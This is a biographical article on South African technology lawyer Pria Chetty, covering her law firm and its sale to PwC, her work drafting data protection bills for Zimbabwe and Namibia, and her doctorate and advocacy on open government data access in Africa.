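# Pria Chetty: South African technology lawyer and head of Research ICT Africa

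## Legal training and the founding of Chetty Law

Pria Chetty is a South African attorney and digital policy specialist. Since mid-2025 she has led Research ICT Africa, a think tank that studies digital policy across the continent (ICT stands for information and communication technology). She previously worked in commercial law, first at a technology law firm and then at her own firm, Chetty Law, which she founded in 2007. In 2011 she sold it to the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), where she ran a technology law practice. She later advised the African Union and the United Nations telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union, on data protection. She also founded a second business, EndCode, and held posts at the British foreign ministry and the consultancy Genesis Analytics. According to Research ICT Africa, she also has a doctorate from the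 University of Cape Town, on legal reforms that would open up government data.

### Training and admission as an attorney

Practising lawyers in South Africa are either attorneys or advocates. Attorneys work directly with clients, giving advice, drafting contracts and preparing cases. Advocates specialise in arguing cases in court, usually on an attorney's instructions. To become an attorney, a law graduate normally works under an established practitioner as a "candidate attorney", passes professional examinations and applies to the High Court for admission. This is why the full title is "attorney of the High Court of South Africa", though it does not mean that the holder argues cases there. Mokgere Masipa's career record, published by the Supreme Court of Appeal, shows the usual sequence. Masipa earned a Bachelor of Laws degree in 1998, became a candidate attorney in 2001, was admitted in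 2002 and gained a separate right of appearance in 2005.

Chetty's public profiles list her title of attorney and her doctorate, but not her first law degree, the university where she earned it, any master's degree or the year she was admitted as an attorney.

If Chetty Law was a firm of attorneys from the start, Chetty was admitted as an attorney in 2007 or earlier, because only an admitted attorney may run such a firm. Research ICT Africa also credits her with more than two decades of experience, which means her career began around 2005 at the latest. A trade press report from about 2011 describes her as an "academic" as well as a lawyer, which would fit a teaching post, though her profiles mention none.

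### What technology law covered

In the 2000s, "technology law" was largely a label for several bodies of law that mattered to the same clients. The newest of them dealt with electronic transactions. South Africa's contract law had developed in a paper-based world, as the legal scholar Pistorius (2008) observed, and it was unclear how its rules applied to an email or a click. The government began work on the problem in 1999, and Parliament went on to pass the *Electronic Communications and Transactions Act, 2002*, or ECT Act. It became law on 30 August 2002, according to Michalsons, a South African firm that specialises in technology law.

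One stated aim of the ECT Act was to "remove and prevent barriers to electronic communications and transactions". The Act does not require anyone to do business electronically, and it leaves the ordinary law of contract in place. It covers electronic signatures, consumer protection, internet domain names, suppliers of encryption and "cyber inspectors", and it defines the terms "browser", "home page" and "hyperlink".

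The Act's breadth left lawyers much to argue about, including its rules on typing errors. Suppose a shopper who wants one printer types 11 into an online order form, and a computer program accepts the order. The sale is both a consumer transaction and what the Act calls an automated transaction, meaning one in which, on at least one side, no human reviews the messages in the ordinary course of business. Pistorius pointed out that the drafters had not aligned the provisions for the two kinds of transaction. Depending on which provisions a court applied, the contract might be void, meaning it never existed in law, or voidable, meaning it stood until the shopper cancelled it. The seller carried the risk either way, and Pistorius thought an amendment was essential.

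Telecommunications was a separate and older line of legal work. The Electronic Communications Act of 2005, which is distinct from the ECT Act, governs communications networks and services, broadcasting and the use of radio spectrum, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal guides. The Independent Communications Authority of South Africa issues the licences, and lawyers help companies obtain them and contest their terms. Neither the press coverage of Chetty's firm nor her later profiles mention licensing work or telecoms clients, so it is unclear whether she did any of this work in private practice.

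Software contracts needed no special statute and were the everyday work of the field. Michalsons' *information technology law*, a description of the firm's services, lists large agreements for software and related services alongside advice on open-source software and the registration of encryption providers.

Privacy was the least developed part. The Constitution protects it as a right, and the ECT Act contained some principles for handling personal information, but businesses could choose whether to adopt them. A bill for a general data protection law, which would limit how organisations collect, use and share information about identifiable people, was before Parliament from 2009 and became the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) in 2013. POPIA binds public and private bodies, and its definition of personal information covers names, identity numbers, medical and employment history,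 biometric data, location and online identifiers. An independent body, the Information Regulator, enforces it. The law firm Werksmans notes that the Act came into full force only in 2021, so clients could prepare for it but did not have to comply with it while Chetty Law existed.

The Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000 (PAIA), by contrast, lets people request records that the state holds, and lists the grounds on which officials may refuse. It also covers private bodies, but only when the requester needs the record to exercise or protect a right. The most routine consequence for a company is that it must publish a manual on access to its records and put that manual on its website, a requirement covered in Bizcommunity's *Legal requirements for your e-commerce business*. PAIA later became the subject of Chetty's doctorate.

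### From Buys Incorporated to Chetty Law

Chetty's first known employer was Buys Incorporated, a law firm with a reputation in information technology. The only evidence that she worked there is another lawyer's remark in ITWeb's 2011 news report *PwC snaps up Chetty Law*, and the remark doesn't include dates or a job title. The accounting firm Deloitte later bought Buys and absorbed it into its own legal practice. It is unclear whether Chetty had left by then.

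Buys tried to create demand for its expertise. While the ECT Act was still a bill, the firm and its partner Trust Online surveyed South African e-commerce sites to see how many would comply. Bizcommunity's *SA websites not ready for ECT Bill compliance* reported that 47% of the sites had no legal notices at all. Another 10.9% had all the essential notices, but most of those notices fell short of what the bill required. Only one site, the online shop Kalahari.net, complied in full. The report does not give the number of sites surveyed, and a firm that sold compliance advice had an obvious interest in finding non-compliance. Still, the survey gives a fair idea of the market, in which thousands of businesses were about to face new legal duties and many had not started preparing. Nothing links Chetty to the survey.

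Chetty set up Chetty Law in 2007, five years after the ECT Act. She told ITWeb that the firm's purpose was to promote and provide specialist technology law services in Africa, especially in South Africa. The African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG) calls the firm "leading" in its profile of her, but the word is typical of speaker biographies and hard to test. Press reports on the firm do not name its clients or give its turnover or staff size.

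The best evidence of what the firm advised on is a talk Chetty gave to marketers in Johannesburg, which Bizcommunity covered in *Marketers' legal challenges in post-apartheid SA*. The article is undated but was probably published around 2011, since she listed the regulations under the Consumer Protection Act as a new concern, along with the personal information bill. She said that marketers now worked under many overlapping rules (statutes, case law, industry codes and the Constitution) and tended to overlook the legal consequences of ordinary business habits.

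She told them that an email or text message has the same legal force as paper, so a customer who ticks a box may have concluded a contract, and that the law attributes a message to the person who sent it. Online sellers had to identify themselves and their directors, give contact details and keep records of their contracts. They also had to use a safe payment system, and would be responsible if someone stole a customer's card details. She expected the stakes to grow quickly as mobile purchases rose from 15% of all purchasing to 64% by 2015. The article cites no source for either figure.

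Chetty's reported remarks on unsolicited email seem to conflict. She said that "consent is essential for email marketing," but also that marketers could email everyone, provided they had a record of where they got the contact details. She was probably describing two different legal regimes. In 2011, the ECT Act let a business email strangers if it offered them a way to unsubscribe and could tell them, on request, where it had found their details. The bill that became POPIA moved towards requiring prior consent, with an exception for existing customers, so marketers would have been wise to prepare for that change.

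The ECT Act protects internet service providers from liability only if they belong to a recognised industry body and follow its code of conduct, and the protection depends on what they do with the material. Bizcommunity reports that Chetty told the audience, incorrectly, that the Act frees all providers from any form of liability, though the reporter may have shortened a longer answer.

She ended by arguing that the statutes were there to promote trade and were not the burden that many marketers took them for, but that there had to be a balance "because rights are not absolute". This was a commercial lawyer's view of regulation, fairly reassuring to an audience of marketers, and she still held it ten years later. In Think with Google's *1 Minute With … Pria Chetty* (2021), she said that lawmakers could never predict innovation and that the best they could do was follow it with a balanced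 law that enables new uses of information while protecting privacy. By then she had also headed the regulation council of the South African branch of the IAB, the online advertising industry's trade body.

### The sale to PwC

PwC announced on 1 August 2011 that it had bought Chetty Law (Naidoo, 2011, *PwC buys technology law firm Chetty Law*). The firm was to become part of PwC on 1 September. The price was not disclosed.

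PwC, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms, explained its interest in a small law practice by pointing to its clients' needs. It said that new laws on the web, social media and smart devices had made legal liability a subject for company boards, and that demand for specialist advice had risen. PwC already sold technology consulting but told ITWeb that it lacked the legal advice to go with it. Mark O'Flaherty, a partner at PwC South Africa, said the firm was gathering its technology practices "under one umbrella" so that it could offer clients a single service. In Naidoo's report, he said PwC wanted to become a dominant player in technology.

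PwC also had a financial reason, which it did not mention. According to Consultancy.uk's *Law firm Camford from Singapore joins PwC network* (2014), competition was intensifying and margins were falling in accounting, audit and tax, while legal services still offered the big firms room to grow. By 2014 PwC's legal network had more than 2,400 experts in 80 countries. The financial reason seems to explain the purchase at least as well as the new laws on social media do, though the article describes the industry in general, not the decision about Chetty Law.

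PwC acquired Chetty Law and planned a new "technology and innovation legal" area within its own technology practice. The Singapore firm Camford instead agreed to join PwC's legal network and remain independent within it. South African professional rules have long restricted attorneys from sharing their fees with non-attorneys. It is unclear how PwC arranged the new practice to satisfy these rules, and neither news report addresses the question.

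Naidoo reported that Chetty saw the deal partly as an opportunity to define technology and innovation law as a practice area in South Africa. Paul Jacobson, a web and digital media lawyer, told ITWeb that she and her team would gain access to PwC's clients. He thought that the purchase put PwC in competition with technology law firms and with consultancies such as Deloitte, and he wondered whether other large consultancies would now start buying niche legal businesses. He added that Deloitte had already done the same with Buys Incorporated, a technology law firm where Chetty had worked.

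Jacobson also remarked that virtually every major law firm in the country had an IT law department competing with the small specialists. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr, for example, advertised in its *Corporate Alert 12 June 2017* that its technology practice had held the top rating in the legal directory Chambers Global for seven years, or since about the time of the PwC deal. A four-year-old firm competing with such rivals had expertise but not much reach, and PwC could extend it. ITWeb reported that PwC's new practice would serve the "ICT for development" sector as well as corporate clients. Projects in that sector use digital technology for social and economic development, and much of Chetty's later work would be in this field.

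Chetty headed PwC's technology law practice for Southern Africa, according to *Pria Chetty*, a speaker profile from ICEGOV, a conference series on electronic government. The profile has no start or end date for the post. Her data protection missions to African governments date from 2013, and it is unclear whether she had left PwC by then.

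## Advising African governments on data protection law

By April 2013 Chetty was working for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as an international legal expert on data protection. Her job was to help governments write laws like POPIA, which South Africa was about to adopt.

### HIPSSA and the SADC model law

The work was part of Support for Harmonization of the ICT Policies in Sub-Sahara Africa (HIPSSA), a project the ITU ran with money from the European Union. Its purpose was partly commercial. Personal data crosses a border whenever a bank or phone company operates in two countries, and it moves more easily if both have similar laws. HIPSSA produced model laws on data protection, electronic transactions and cybercrime for the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc of 16 states. A model law is a template that national parliaments can change as they like,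 and it has no force in a country until the parliament there passes its own version.

It is unclear whether Chetty had any part in writing the data protection template. An early version, ITU's *Draft Southern African Development Community (SADC) Model Law on Data Protection* (March 2011), dates from when she was still running Chetty Law, and its disclaimer refers only to "the author(s)". Her slides from 2013 mention the drafting without naming a drafter. The documents do show that she adapted the template for particular countries.

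The model law seems to have influenced legislation in the region, though how much is debatable. According to *Continuing and Emerging Issues for Data Protection Authorities*, a review by the press freedom group MISA Zimbabwe, at least 12 SADC states had a data protection law by 2023, and the model law had informed most of the region's laws. South Africa's bill, for one, was already before Parliament two years before the 2011 draft of the model law. MISA Zimbabwe also considered it a clear shortcoming that the model law is not binding. West African states, by contrast, adopted a binding agreement on data protection.

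### From a model law to a national bill

In *Presentation on Zimbabwe Data Protection Bill*, Chetty explained to officials and other interested parties in Harare how a model law is converted into a national bill, a process lawyers call "transposition". At the regional level, researchers first studied international and regional frameworks to establish what a data protection law had to do, and the model law compiled the best practice they found. The next step was a national assessment of whether Zimbabwe already had a dedicated data protection law and which of its other laws affected privacy. The provisions of the model law were then set beside existing Zimbabwean law in what Chetty called a "cross-walk table". The drafters used that comparison to decide what the bill should contain.

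Mirirai Svotwa, a local lawyer, carried out the assessment. In *National Assessment Report, Data Protection Law Zimbabwe*, Svotwa (2013) found no dedicated law, only partial protections in other statutes. The Census and Statistics Act, for example, restricted the disclosure of information that could identify census participants. The Banking Act restricted what the central bank's registrar and a bank's auditors could disclose, but did not fully protect the data that banks collected from customers. Drafters can use such a comparison to see which gaps the new bill has to fill.

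Svotwa also found little demand for the law in Zimbabwe. Reports of data theft were so rare that data protection might seem "futuristic", though she expected the risk to grow as more transactions became electronic.

The drafters quickly produced a complete text, about three months after the project's first mission to Harare. ITU's *Republic of Zimbabwe*, a list of the project's events there, dates that mission to 25–26 March 2013 and a second to 15–18 July. The catalogue entry for ICT Policy Africa's *Data Protection Bill Zimbabwe First Draft June 2013 Version 1 (2)* (2013) dates the first draft to the end of June.

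The process in Namibia was much the same. The two missions to Windhoek took place on 29–30 April and 22–26 July 2013, according to ITU's *Republic of Namibia*. Chetty was on the agenda for the first afternoon, right after a Namibian lawyer's assessment of existing law. She also prepared a questionnaire for the Namibian ministry and other interested parties, and outlined it in *Presentation Data Protection Law/Policy International Perspectives*. Its questions covered how the law would affect their organisations and industries, and what was practical in their market.

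At the second mission the Namibians received a draft policy and a draft bill. Chetty's *Presentation of the Draft Data Protection Policy for Namibia* set out the policy, which committed the government to a set of principles that the bill would turn into law. The principles closely follow the privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and Chetty cited those guidelines in her introduction. The borrowing shows in an instruction to "member countries" to keep their procedures simple, which makes sense in guidelines for the OECD's members but not in a policy for Namibia alone.

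To avoid hindering trade, the policy also advised Namibia against restricting transfers of personal data to countries with compatible protection, and against privacy rules that obstructed transfers more than privacy required. Chetty had similarly told marketers in Johannesburg that regulation was there to promote trade.

She also advised Rwanda's ICT ministry, although Rwanda is outside SADC. *Training /Data Protection Law* (Chetty, 2013) outlines a session planned there for July, when she had work in three countries. The session was to include case studies, news headlines and an explanation of the basic terms.

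### What the Zimbabwe draft contained

The draft regulated the relationship between a "data subject", the person the information describes, and a "data controller", whoever decides why and how to process it. If a clinic keeps patient files, the patient is the data subject and the clinic is the controller. "Processing" covered almost anything done with personal data, including holding it.

Under the draft, a controller had to collect information for a specific and legitimate purpose, tell the person what it was, and collect only what was needed for it. The controller had to keep the information accurate, confidential and secure, and could not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. It also had to notify a new regulator of its processing and be able to show that it complied. It would usually need the person's consent to process sensitive information, such as health records,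 political opinions or trade union membership.

Data subjects could see the information a controller held about them, and could ask the controller to correct it, delete it or temporarily limit access to it. They also gained some protection against automated decisions.

The regulator was to be an independent Data Protection Authority. Svotwa explained that it would have its own board, with members who knew law, data protection and information technology, and would be funded by the Treasury and by penalties. It would first warn a controller that broke the rules, then issue a formal notice, and only then impose a penalty of up to US$5,000. The draft also created criminal offences, punishable by a fine of up to US$1,000 or up to seven years in prison.

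The draft restricted transfers of personal information abroad. It also applied to controllers based outside Zimbabwe if they processed data with equipment inside the country, unless the data was only passing through.

The bill had large exceptions. Chetty listed national security and journalism among the areas where it would apply only in part. According to Svotwa, it would not apply at all to information held by the intelligence or security services.

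### Automated decisions by a lender and by a public agency

Chetty cited automated decision-making as one reason to have a data protection law, and the draft restricted the use of personal profiles to make decisions about people. This is the earliest documented instance of her work addressing a question now asked about AI: what someone can do when an automated decision goes against them. The European Union's 1995 data protection directive already had a similar rule, though lawmakers then had much simpler software in mind.

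Suppose a woman applies online for a loan from a bank in Harare. Software profiles her using her income, past debts and similar facts, and refuses the loan before any employee has looked at the application. The bank decides why and how to process her data, so it is a controller and the restriction applies.

Chetty's Namibian colleague Samson Muhapi used almost the same case in *Presentation of the Draft Data Protection Legislation for Namibia*. He also explained what the applicant could then demand, which Chetty's slides on Zimbabwe do not cover. In his example, a customer applies online for a loan to buy furniture, and software that relies on "pre-established ratios and statistics" immediately refuses the application. The customer could insist that the bank re-examine it after an interview with an adviser. At the interview he might mention a recent inheritance, or discover that the bank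 had confused him with a debtor of the same name. The bank could still refuse the loan after the interview.

If a public agency in Harare used the same kind of software to refuse someone a grant, the restriction would apply only if the agency counted as a controller. The draft defined a controller as a person or company "excluding a public body". A public body could be a controller only where a statute determined the purpose and means of the processing and designated that body as the controller.

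The same words appear in the bill itself, ICT Policy Africa's *Draft Data Protection Bill*, so the exclusion was not a mistake in the slides. It also does not seem to come from the model law. Svotwa recommended adopting the model law "with the necessary amendments", and gave as an example limiting the bill to non-public institutions. Zimbabwe already had an Access to Information and Protection of Privacy Act for public bodies, and she wanted the two laws to work side by side.

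But for the refused grant applicant, the older Act was a poor substitute. According to Svotwa's summary, he could pay a fee to see his record and ask the agency to correct it, and a media commission could comment on the privacy implications of automated systems. Her summary includes no right to contest a computer's decision. He was therefore worse off than the bank's customer, who could at least try another bank.

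The policy that Chetty presented in Windhoek the same month defines a controller in nearly the same words but includes public bodies, so a Namibian agency would have been a controller. This difference suggests that the Zimbabwean exclusion reflected Zimbabwe's existing law rather than a belief on Chetty's part that the state should be exempt.

### What became of the drafts

Zimbabwe took eight years to pass a data protection law. The Parliament of Zimbabwe's *Cyber and Data Protection Act, 2021* (2021) keeps much of the 2013 wording, including almost all of the long definitions of personal information and sensitive data, but some of the changes are important.

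One difference between the draft and the Act is the definition of "processing", which meant operations on "personal data" in the draft but means operations on "data" in the Act. Veritas, a group that monitors Zimbabwean legislation, objected in The Zimbabwean's *The Cyber and Data Protection Act* (2026) that any organisation that keeps any data on a computer is now "processing" it and must comply with the Act. Veritas considered the Act's aim laudable but its drafting too broad and often vague.

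The Act also counts public bodies as controllers, which closes the gap in the draft. In April 2026 Zimbabwe's ICT minister stressed that ministries and state-owned companies, as well as private firms, must comply (Post On Sunday, 2026). In principle, the grant applicant now has the same right as the borrower not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects.

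However, the right does not apply if the person consented to the automated decision, or if the decision is "based on a provision established by law". A lender can put a consent clause in its application form. A borrower who needs the money will probably accept it, although she could argue that her consent was not "freely given", as the Act's definition requires. A public agency may not need consent if a statute authorises the automated decision.

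The Act gives neither applicant a right to be heard by a human, which was the point of Muhapi's example. An earlier bill may have come closer. Its explanatory memorandum, ICNL's *Cyber Security and Data Protection*, mentions a "measure of recourse" against automated processing. The minister could still fill the gap, because the Act allows regulations on how people exercise this right. In the meantime a rejected applicant can ask to see the data, have errors corrected and complain to the regulator.

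The Act makes the existing telecommunications regulator, POTRAZ, the data protection regulator, instead of creating the new body that the 2013 draft proposed. A POTRAZ official told MISA Zimbabwe that a separate authority would have cost more and taken longer to set up. Under the Act, nobody may direct POTRAZ in its data protection work, but MISA Zimbabwe doubted that this was enough. Telecommunications law lets the minister give POTRAZ's board policy directions and, after consulting the president, have it reverse decisions. The 2013 draft might not have avoided this problem, since Svotwa described its proposed authority as having the "same set up" as POTRAZ.

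The Act's restrictions on transfers abroad are in line with the earlier plan. A controller may send personal information only to a country or organisation with an adequate level of protection. Exceptions include the person's unambiguous consent, the performance of a contract with that person and important public interests.

Mutiro goes further, arguing in a scholarly article that the Act puts cybersecurity ahead of privacy. The Act's stated object is indeed "to increase cyber security". The Centre for Human rights, University of Pretoria's *Digital Rights Landscape in SADC Report* traces the problem back to HIPSSA, whose regional framework it calls flawed and blames for some cyber laws that infringe human rights. But HIPSSA also produced a model law on cybercrime, and the report criticizes cyber laws in general, so it is hard to say how much of the criticism applies to the data protection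 work in which Chetty took part.

Namibia's bill moved more slowly. The information ministry held a public consultation in 2013 on a draft that followed the SADC model law, and later asked the Council of Europe and the Commonwealth Secretariat to help prepare a new version. EEAS's *The Council of Europe and Commonwealth supports Namibia in the drafting process* (2020), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, reported drafting workshops in February 2020 and a hope that Parliament would pass the bill by the end of that year. Parliament did not pass it by then, and the ministry published a revised draft in 2022. In 2023, MISA Zimbabwe still listed Namibia among the countries with only a draft.

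In an article for African Internet Rights' *Digital Rights Southern Africa*, the journalist Frederico Links criticised one of the later drafts of Namibia's data protection bill for weakening people's rights over their data. It is unclear whether Namibia had passed the bill by late 2026.

The need for data protection law became easier to see in March 2026, when a ransomware group attacked the Namibia Airports Company. The group claimed to have taken about 500 gigabytes of data, including customer and staff records, according to allAfrica's *Namibia's Digital Economy Needs Cybersecurity As Much As It Needs Connectivity* (2026). The company later confirmed that stolen files had appeared on the dark web.

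### EndCode and later advisory posts

Chetty founded her second business, EndCode, to advise on technology law and policy, and was its Africa regional director. According to AfriSIG, she managed a team whose clients included multinational technology companies, start-ups, governments and non-governmental organisations. The year she founded EndCode is undocumented, but she was there by May 2021, when she and her colleague Alon Alkalay wrote the Namibia chapter of African Internet Rights' *Privacy and Personal Data Protection in Africa* (2021), a survey of eight countries. Namibia then still had no data protection law, eight years after the missions to Windhoek.

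She was also at EndCode in November 2021, when she told Think with Google that privacy law could only follow innovation. She said such a law has to be in accessible language, because people need to understand how others use their data and who receives it. Asked about leadership, she said it came down to "political will". She did not name any country, but Namibia's bill would have been a fair example, since it had expert drafts and foreign support and still had not passed.

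Chetty also served as data protection adviser to the African Union, but it is unclear when she did so or what she produced. Her ICEGOV profile credits her with leading initiatives to develop "model frameworks and national policies and laws for African countries", but names no document. The same sentence covers her ITU post, and the description closely fits the work in Zimbabwe and Namibia, so it may refer to that work. The African Union has a convention on cyber security and personal data protection, and later adopted a Data Policy Framework, but the profile does not connect her with either.

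Chetty headed policy and programmes in education, skills and digital matters at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, according to ICEGOV, which gives no dates. The ministry has had that name only since September 2020, so she probably held the post after that, unless the profile used the new name for one of its predecessors. She has also appeared on a "Top 50 Inspiring Women in Tech" list, but the year is unconfirmed.

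Chetty led the digital policy and regulation practice at Genesis Analytics, a South African consultancy. Her job explicitly included AI regulation, along with data protection, cybersecurity, digital trade and open data policy. She was still working on her doctorate while at Genesis. The dates of this post are undocumented, but she presumably left by mid-2025, when she took over as head of Research ICT Africa.

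## Access to government data and the debate over data governance

Chetty's doctorate dealt with getting data out of government and to people who could use it, which is almost the opposite of data protection law's aim of restricting the use of personal data. Open government data is data that the state releases for anyone to use, without a request for each record. Much of it, such as rainfall figures or budgets, doesn't describe individuals and raises no privacy problem. But data on health, schooling and welfare starts out as information about individuals. A patient gives a clinic her details so that it can treat her, and if they are released as open data, a stranger might reuse them for something she never agreed to. Removing her name helps, though in a small village her age and diagnosis may be enough to identify her.

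Chetty helped to develop the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' draft guidelines, *Lignes directrices africaines sur la promotion et l'exploitation de l'accès aux données* (2026). In the foreword, Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo wrote that data protection laws have sometimes been used to block legitimate access to data of public interest.

### The doctorate on PAIA reform

Chetty's thesis at the University of Cape Town is titled "Advancing Access to Government Data in a Data for Good Age through PAIA Reform". "Data for good" loosely means using data to benefit society. According to Research ICT Africa (RIA), she examined how South Africa's access-to-information law (PAIA) could enable "responsible access to government-held data for public-interest use", with legal, institutional and governance safeguards to protect people's rights. RIA's summary does not list the amendments she proposed.

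Access for "public-interest use" would be narrower than open data in the strict sense, which anyone may reuse for any purpose, including profit. It would also be narrower than access under PAIA, which lets a person request a record from the state without giving a reason. Somebody would have to decide which uses qualified. A university that studies tuberculosis presumably would qualify, but an insurer that wanted the same figures to set its premiums might not.

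Others had been calling for reform of the Act for some time. Mzekandaba (2021), in *South Africa's PAIA information law needs overhaul for digital age*, reported that Izak Minnaar of the South African National Editors' Forum had called for "proactive disclosure and online access" to become the norm. Proactive disclosure means that an agency publishes information before anyone asks for it. The forum and other groups drafted an amendment bill, separate from Chetty's thesis. On its page about the bill, *PAIA Reform*, Media Monitoring Africa says the Act was progressive for its time but has sometimes frustrated the right it was meant to serve.

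### A request for clinic data

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often public clinics in one province run out of tuberculosis drugs and whether more patients abandon treatment afterwards. The researcher needs monthly figures for every clinic.

Under PAIA as it stands, the researcher fills in Form 2, the standard request form, and sends it to the provincial health department. The department has 30 days to answer. It can extend this once by up to 30 days, for example because the request covers many records. If the department misses the deadline, the law treats its silence as a refusal, which the *PAIA Guide* (2021), an official guide to the Act, calls a "deemed refusal". The researcher can then appeal on Form 4. If the appeal fails, he can complain to the Information Regulator or go to court.

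The drug stock figures don't identify patients, so privacy is no reason to withhold them. The treatment figures are a harder case because the department must refuse access if granting it would unreasonably disclose personal information about someone else, and a count of one drug-resistant case at a village clinic might do that. If so, the department has to remove the protected part and release the rest. A narrow public interest override applies only if a record would reveal a substantial breach of the law or an imminent and serious risk to public safety or the environment, and the public interest in disclosure clearly outweighs the harm.

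Even if the request succeeds, the result may be of little use to him. PAIA gives access to existing records, so if the clinics report on paper, he may receive hundreds of scanned forms and have to type in the numbers himself. The department can also refuse a very large request if processing it would substantially and unreasonably divert its resources. When next year's figures come out he has to apply again, and so does any other researcher who wants the same data. The procedure works reasonably well for a journalist who wants one contract or inspection report, but poorly for someone who needs a whole dataset and regular updates.

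Under a reform based on proactive disclosure, the department would publish the clinic figures every month in a machine-readable file. The researcher could download it without filling in a form, paying a fee or waiting 30 days. The department could protect patients by replacing very small counts with a range, such as "fewer than five". It could not openly publish the records of individual patients, but if the researcher needed them, it could let him analyse them on its premises and take away only the results. This counts as a form of data access under the draft guidelines of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. It is undocumented whether Chetty's thesis proposes either safeguard.

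Some South African agencies already publish data without waiting for requests. The City of Cape Town has an open data portal with datasets on health, land and demography, according to Michalsons' *Open data and the public sector in South Africa*. However, the portals of Cape Town and eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban, have varied in success. Some scholars argue that cities have to get basic governance right before open data can bring its full benefits, a view endorsed in a Mail & Guardian article. In the clinic example, a change to PAIA would achieve little unless someone in the health department were responsible for collecting the figures, checking them and publishing them on time.

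### Resolution 620 and the African Commission's guidelines

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a body of the African Union, promotes and interprets the continent's main human rights treaty, the African Charter. In November 2024 it adopted Resolution 620, the *Resolution on Promoting and Harnessing Data Access*. The Commission urged states to make data held by public institutions and publicly funded bodies available to the public by default, unless human rights standards justify withholding it. It also told its special rapporteur on freedom of expression and access to information, Topsy-Sonoo, to consult widely and develop standards.

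The resolution extends to private companies. Arends (2024), in *Give us our data back, says AU*, thought it could eventually compel firms such as Google, Meta and TikTok to give African users the access to their own data that Europeans already have. That would require national laws. The resolution makes private data open by default only where there is "an overriding public interest in access".

RIA credits Chetty with leading the development of the guidelines that followed, but other accounts credit a wider group. A coalition called the African Alliance for Access to Data spent 15 months on a draft under Topsy-Sonoo's leadership, according to Media Rights Agenda's *African Alliance on Data Access Presents Draft Guidelines to Special Rapporteur* (2026). That work began in late 2024, before Chetty took over at RIA. RIA hosted one of the consultations, a workshop in Johannesburg on 3 September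 2025. Participants wanted to go beyond access-to-information laws and treat data access as a public good (Research ICT Africa, *Advancing the development of Data Access Guidelines through Resolution 620*, 2025). Chetty probably led RIA's share of a joint effort, or the later stages of the drafting.

The alliance handed over its fourth draft in February 2026. Topsy-Sonoo said she would use it to write her own version, so it is hard to tell which provisions in the published text come from Chetty or her colleagues.

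Topsy-Sonoo (2026), in *Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa*, explained that access to data extends the older right of access to information, which mostly concerned documents, to datasets, metadata (information that describes the data) and other digital resources. The draft's first principle is maximum disclosure of public data and relevant private data. States should adopt open data policies and build systems that proactively publish data in compatible formats. Researchers should be able to obtain data held by online platforms for work in the public interest.

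A state may restrict access to its data only if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is strictly necessary and proportionate. Under this test, a health department could easily justify withholding patients' names but would struggle to justify withholding data on a clinic's drug stocks.

The draft also defines a data subject unusually broadly. The Zimbabwean bill of 2013 limited the term to individuals, but the draft also includes identifiable groups, including communities under customary law, and gives them a right to consent to the collection, processing and distribution of their data. A village could therefore claim a say over its clinic's figures even if they identified no individual patient. This would protect communities from researchers who take data and give nothing back, but it could also make the data harder to release openly.

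The guidelines would not be binding, even after adoption. The Commission presents them as an authoritative interpretation of the Charter's rights to information and development that courts can use in disputes and governments can use as a model for legislation. In that respect they resemble the SADC model law.

The Commission published the draft in April 2026 and took comments until 14 July (Media Rights Agenda, *African Commission Calls for Public Input into Draft Instrument*, 2026). The regional press freedom group MISA (2026) welcomed it but wanted states to require impact assessments before large data projects begin, and to publish them. It also asked for clearer rules on African data held outside the continent and on who is liable when a third party misuses data. In February, according to Media Rights Agenda, Mukelani Dimba of South Africa's Information Regulator had said that increasing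 the supply of data was not enough, because people also needed the awareness and skills to use it.

Topsy-Sonoo had expected the Commission to consider adopting a version of the guidelines later in 2026. Its 89th session closed in Dakar on 21 October, according to APAnews' *African Human Rights Commission Session ends in Dakar* (2026), but it is unclear whether the Commission had adopted them by then.

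RIA also worked on narrower guidelines for the G20 group of large economies on how researchers can get access to public and private data. The chair of the G20's digital economy working group annexed them to the group's final statement, according to RIA's *Guidelines for access to data for researchers*.

### The 2025 panel on data governance

Chetty discussed the wider problem of data governance at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting, on 24 June 2025. Data governance covers the laws, institutions and practices that determine who may collect, see, share and profit from data. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* (2025) labels one speaker "Participant 1", who is almost certainly Chetty. The moderator introduced her as RIA's incoming executive director and called on "Priya" just before the speaker's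 main remarks.

Much of the discussion was about the African Union Data Policy Framework, which the union's Executive Council endorsed in February 2022. According to Digital Watch's *African Union (AU) Data Policy Framework*, the framework gives countries principles and recommendations for their national data systems, and aims to let data move freely and securely across the continent while protecting rights and sharing the benefits fairly. Chetty called it "world-class". RIA was helping governments apply it, and the moderator asked her where they were struggling.

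She said that laws were fragmented, which she considered a global problem. Enforcement was weak, and some regulators had legal mandates too narrow for what governments now expected of them. Institutions also needed money and political will. When RIA advised a country, it first studied the country's politics, infrastructure and existing rights. Lately it had put more emphasis on access-to-information laws and how their provisions on proactive and mandatory disclosure could "open up the data", a topic close to the subject of her thesis.

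Her main complaint was that policymakers paid too little attention to users. She wanted them to ask what people demanded from data systems, what disadvantages they started with, and how laws and institutions could help them take part and benefit. When the moderator asked whether they were not doing enough of this, Chetty replied, "And we're not doing it," and challenged the panel to consider whether its own discussion was any better.

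Bitange Ndemo, Kenya's ambassador to the European Union, wanted to abandon the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cyber security and personal data protection, which he said nobody was implementing. He thought African governments had regulated data "before we even know what data will do to the people", and should first have shown citizens what it could do for them. Svotwa had found little demand for a data protection law in Zimbabwe in 2013, which gives Ndemo's argument some support. But the misuse of people's data can harm them well before they see any benefit from it, and by then a law may come too late for them.

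Chetty spoke next and said "we do have to continue the support" for national data governance frameworks. This amounts to a disagreement with Ndemo, though she did not mention the convention. They may have been closer on open data. Ndemo praised earlier work on open government, and a reformed PAIA would be a rule that produces the kind of visible benefit he wanted to see first.

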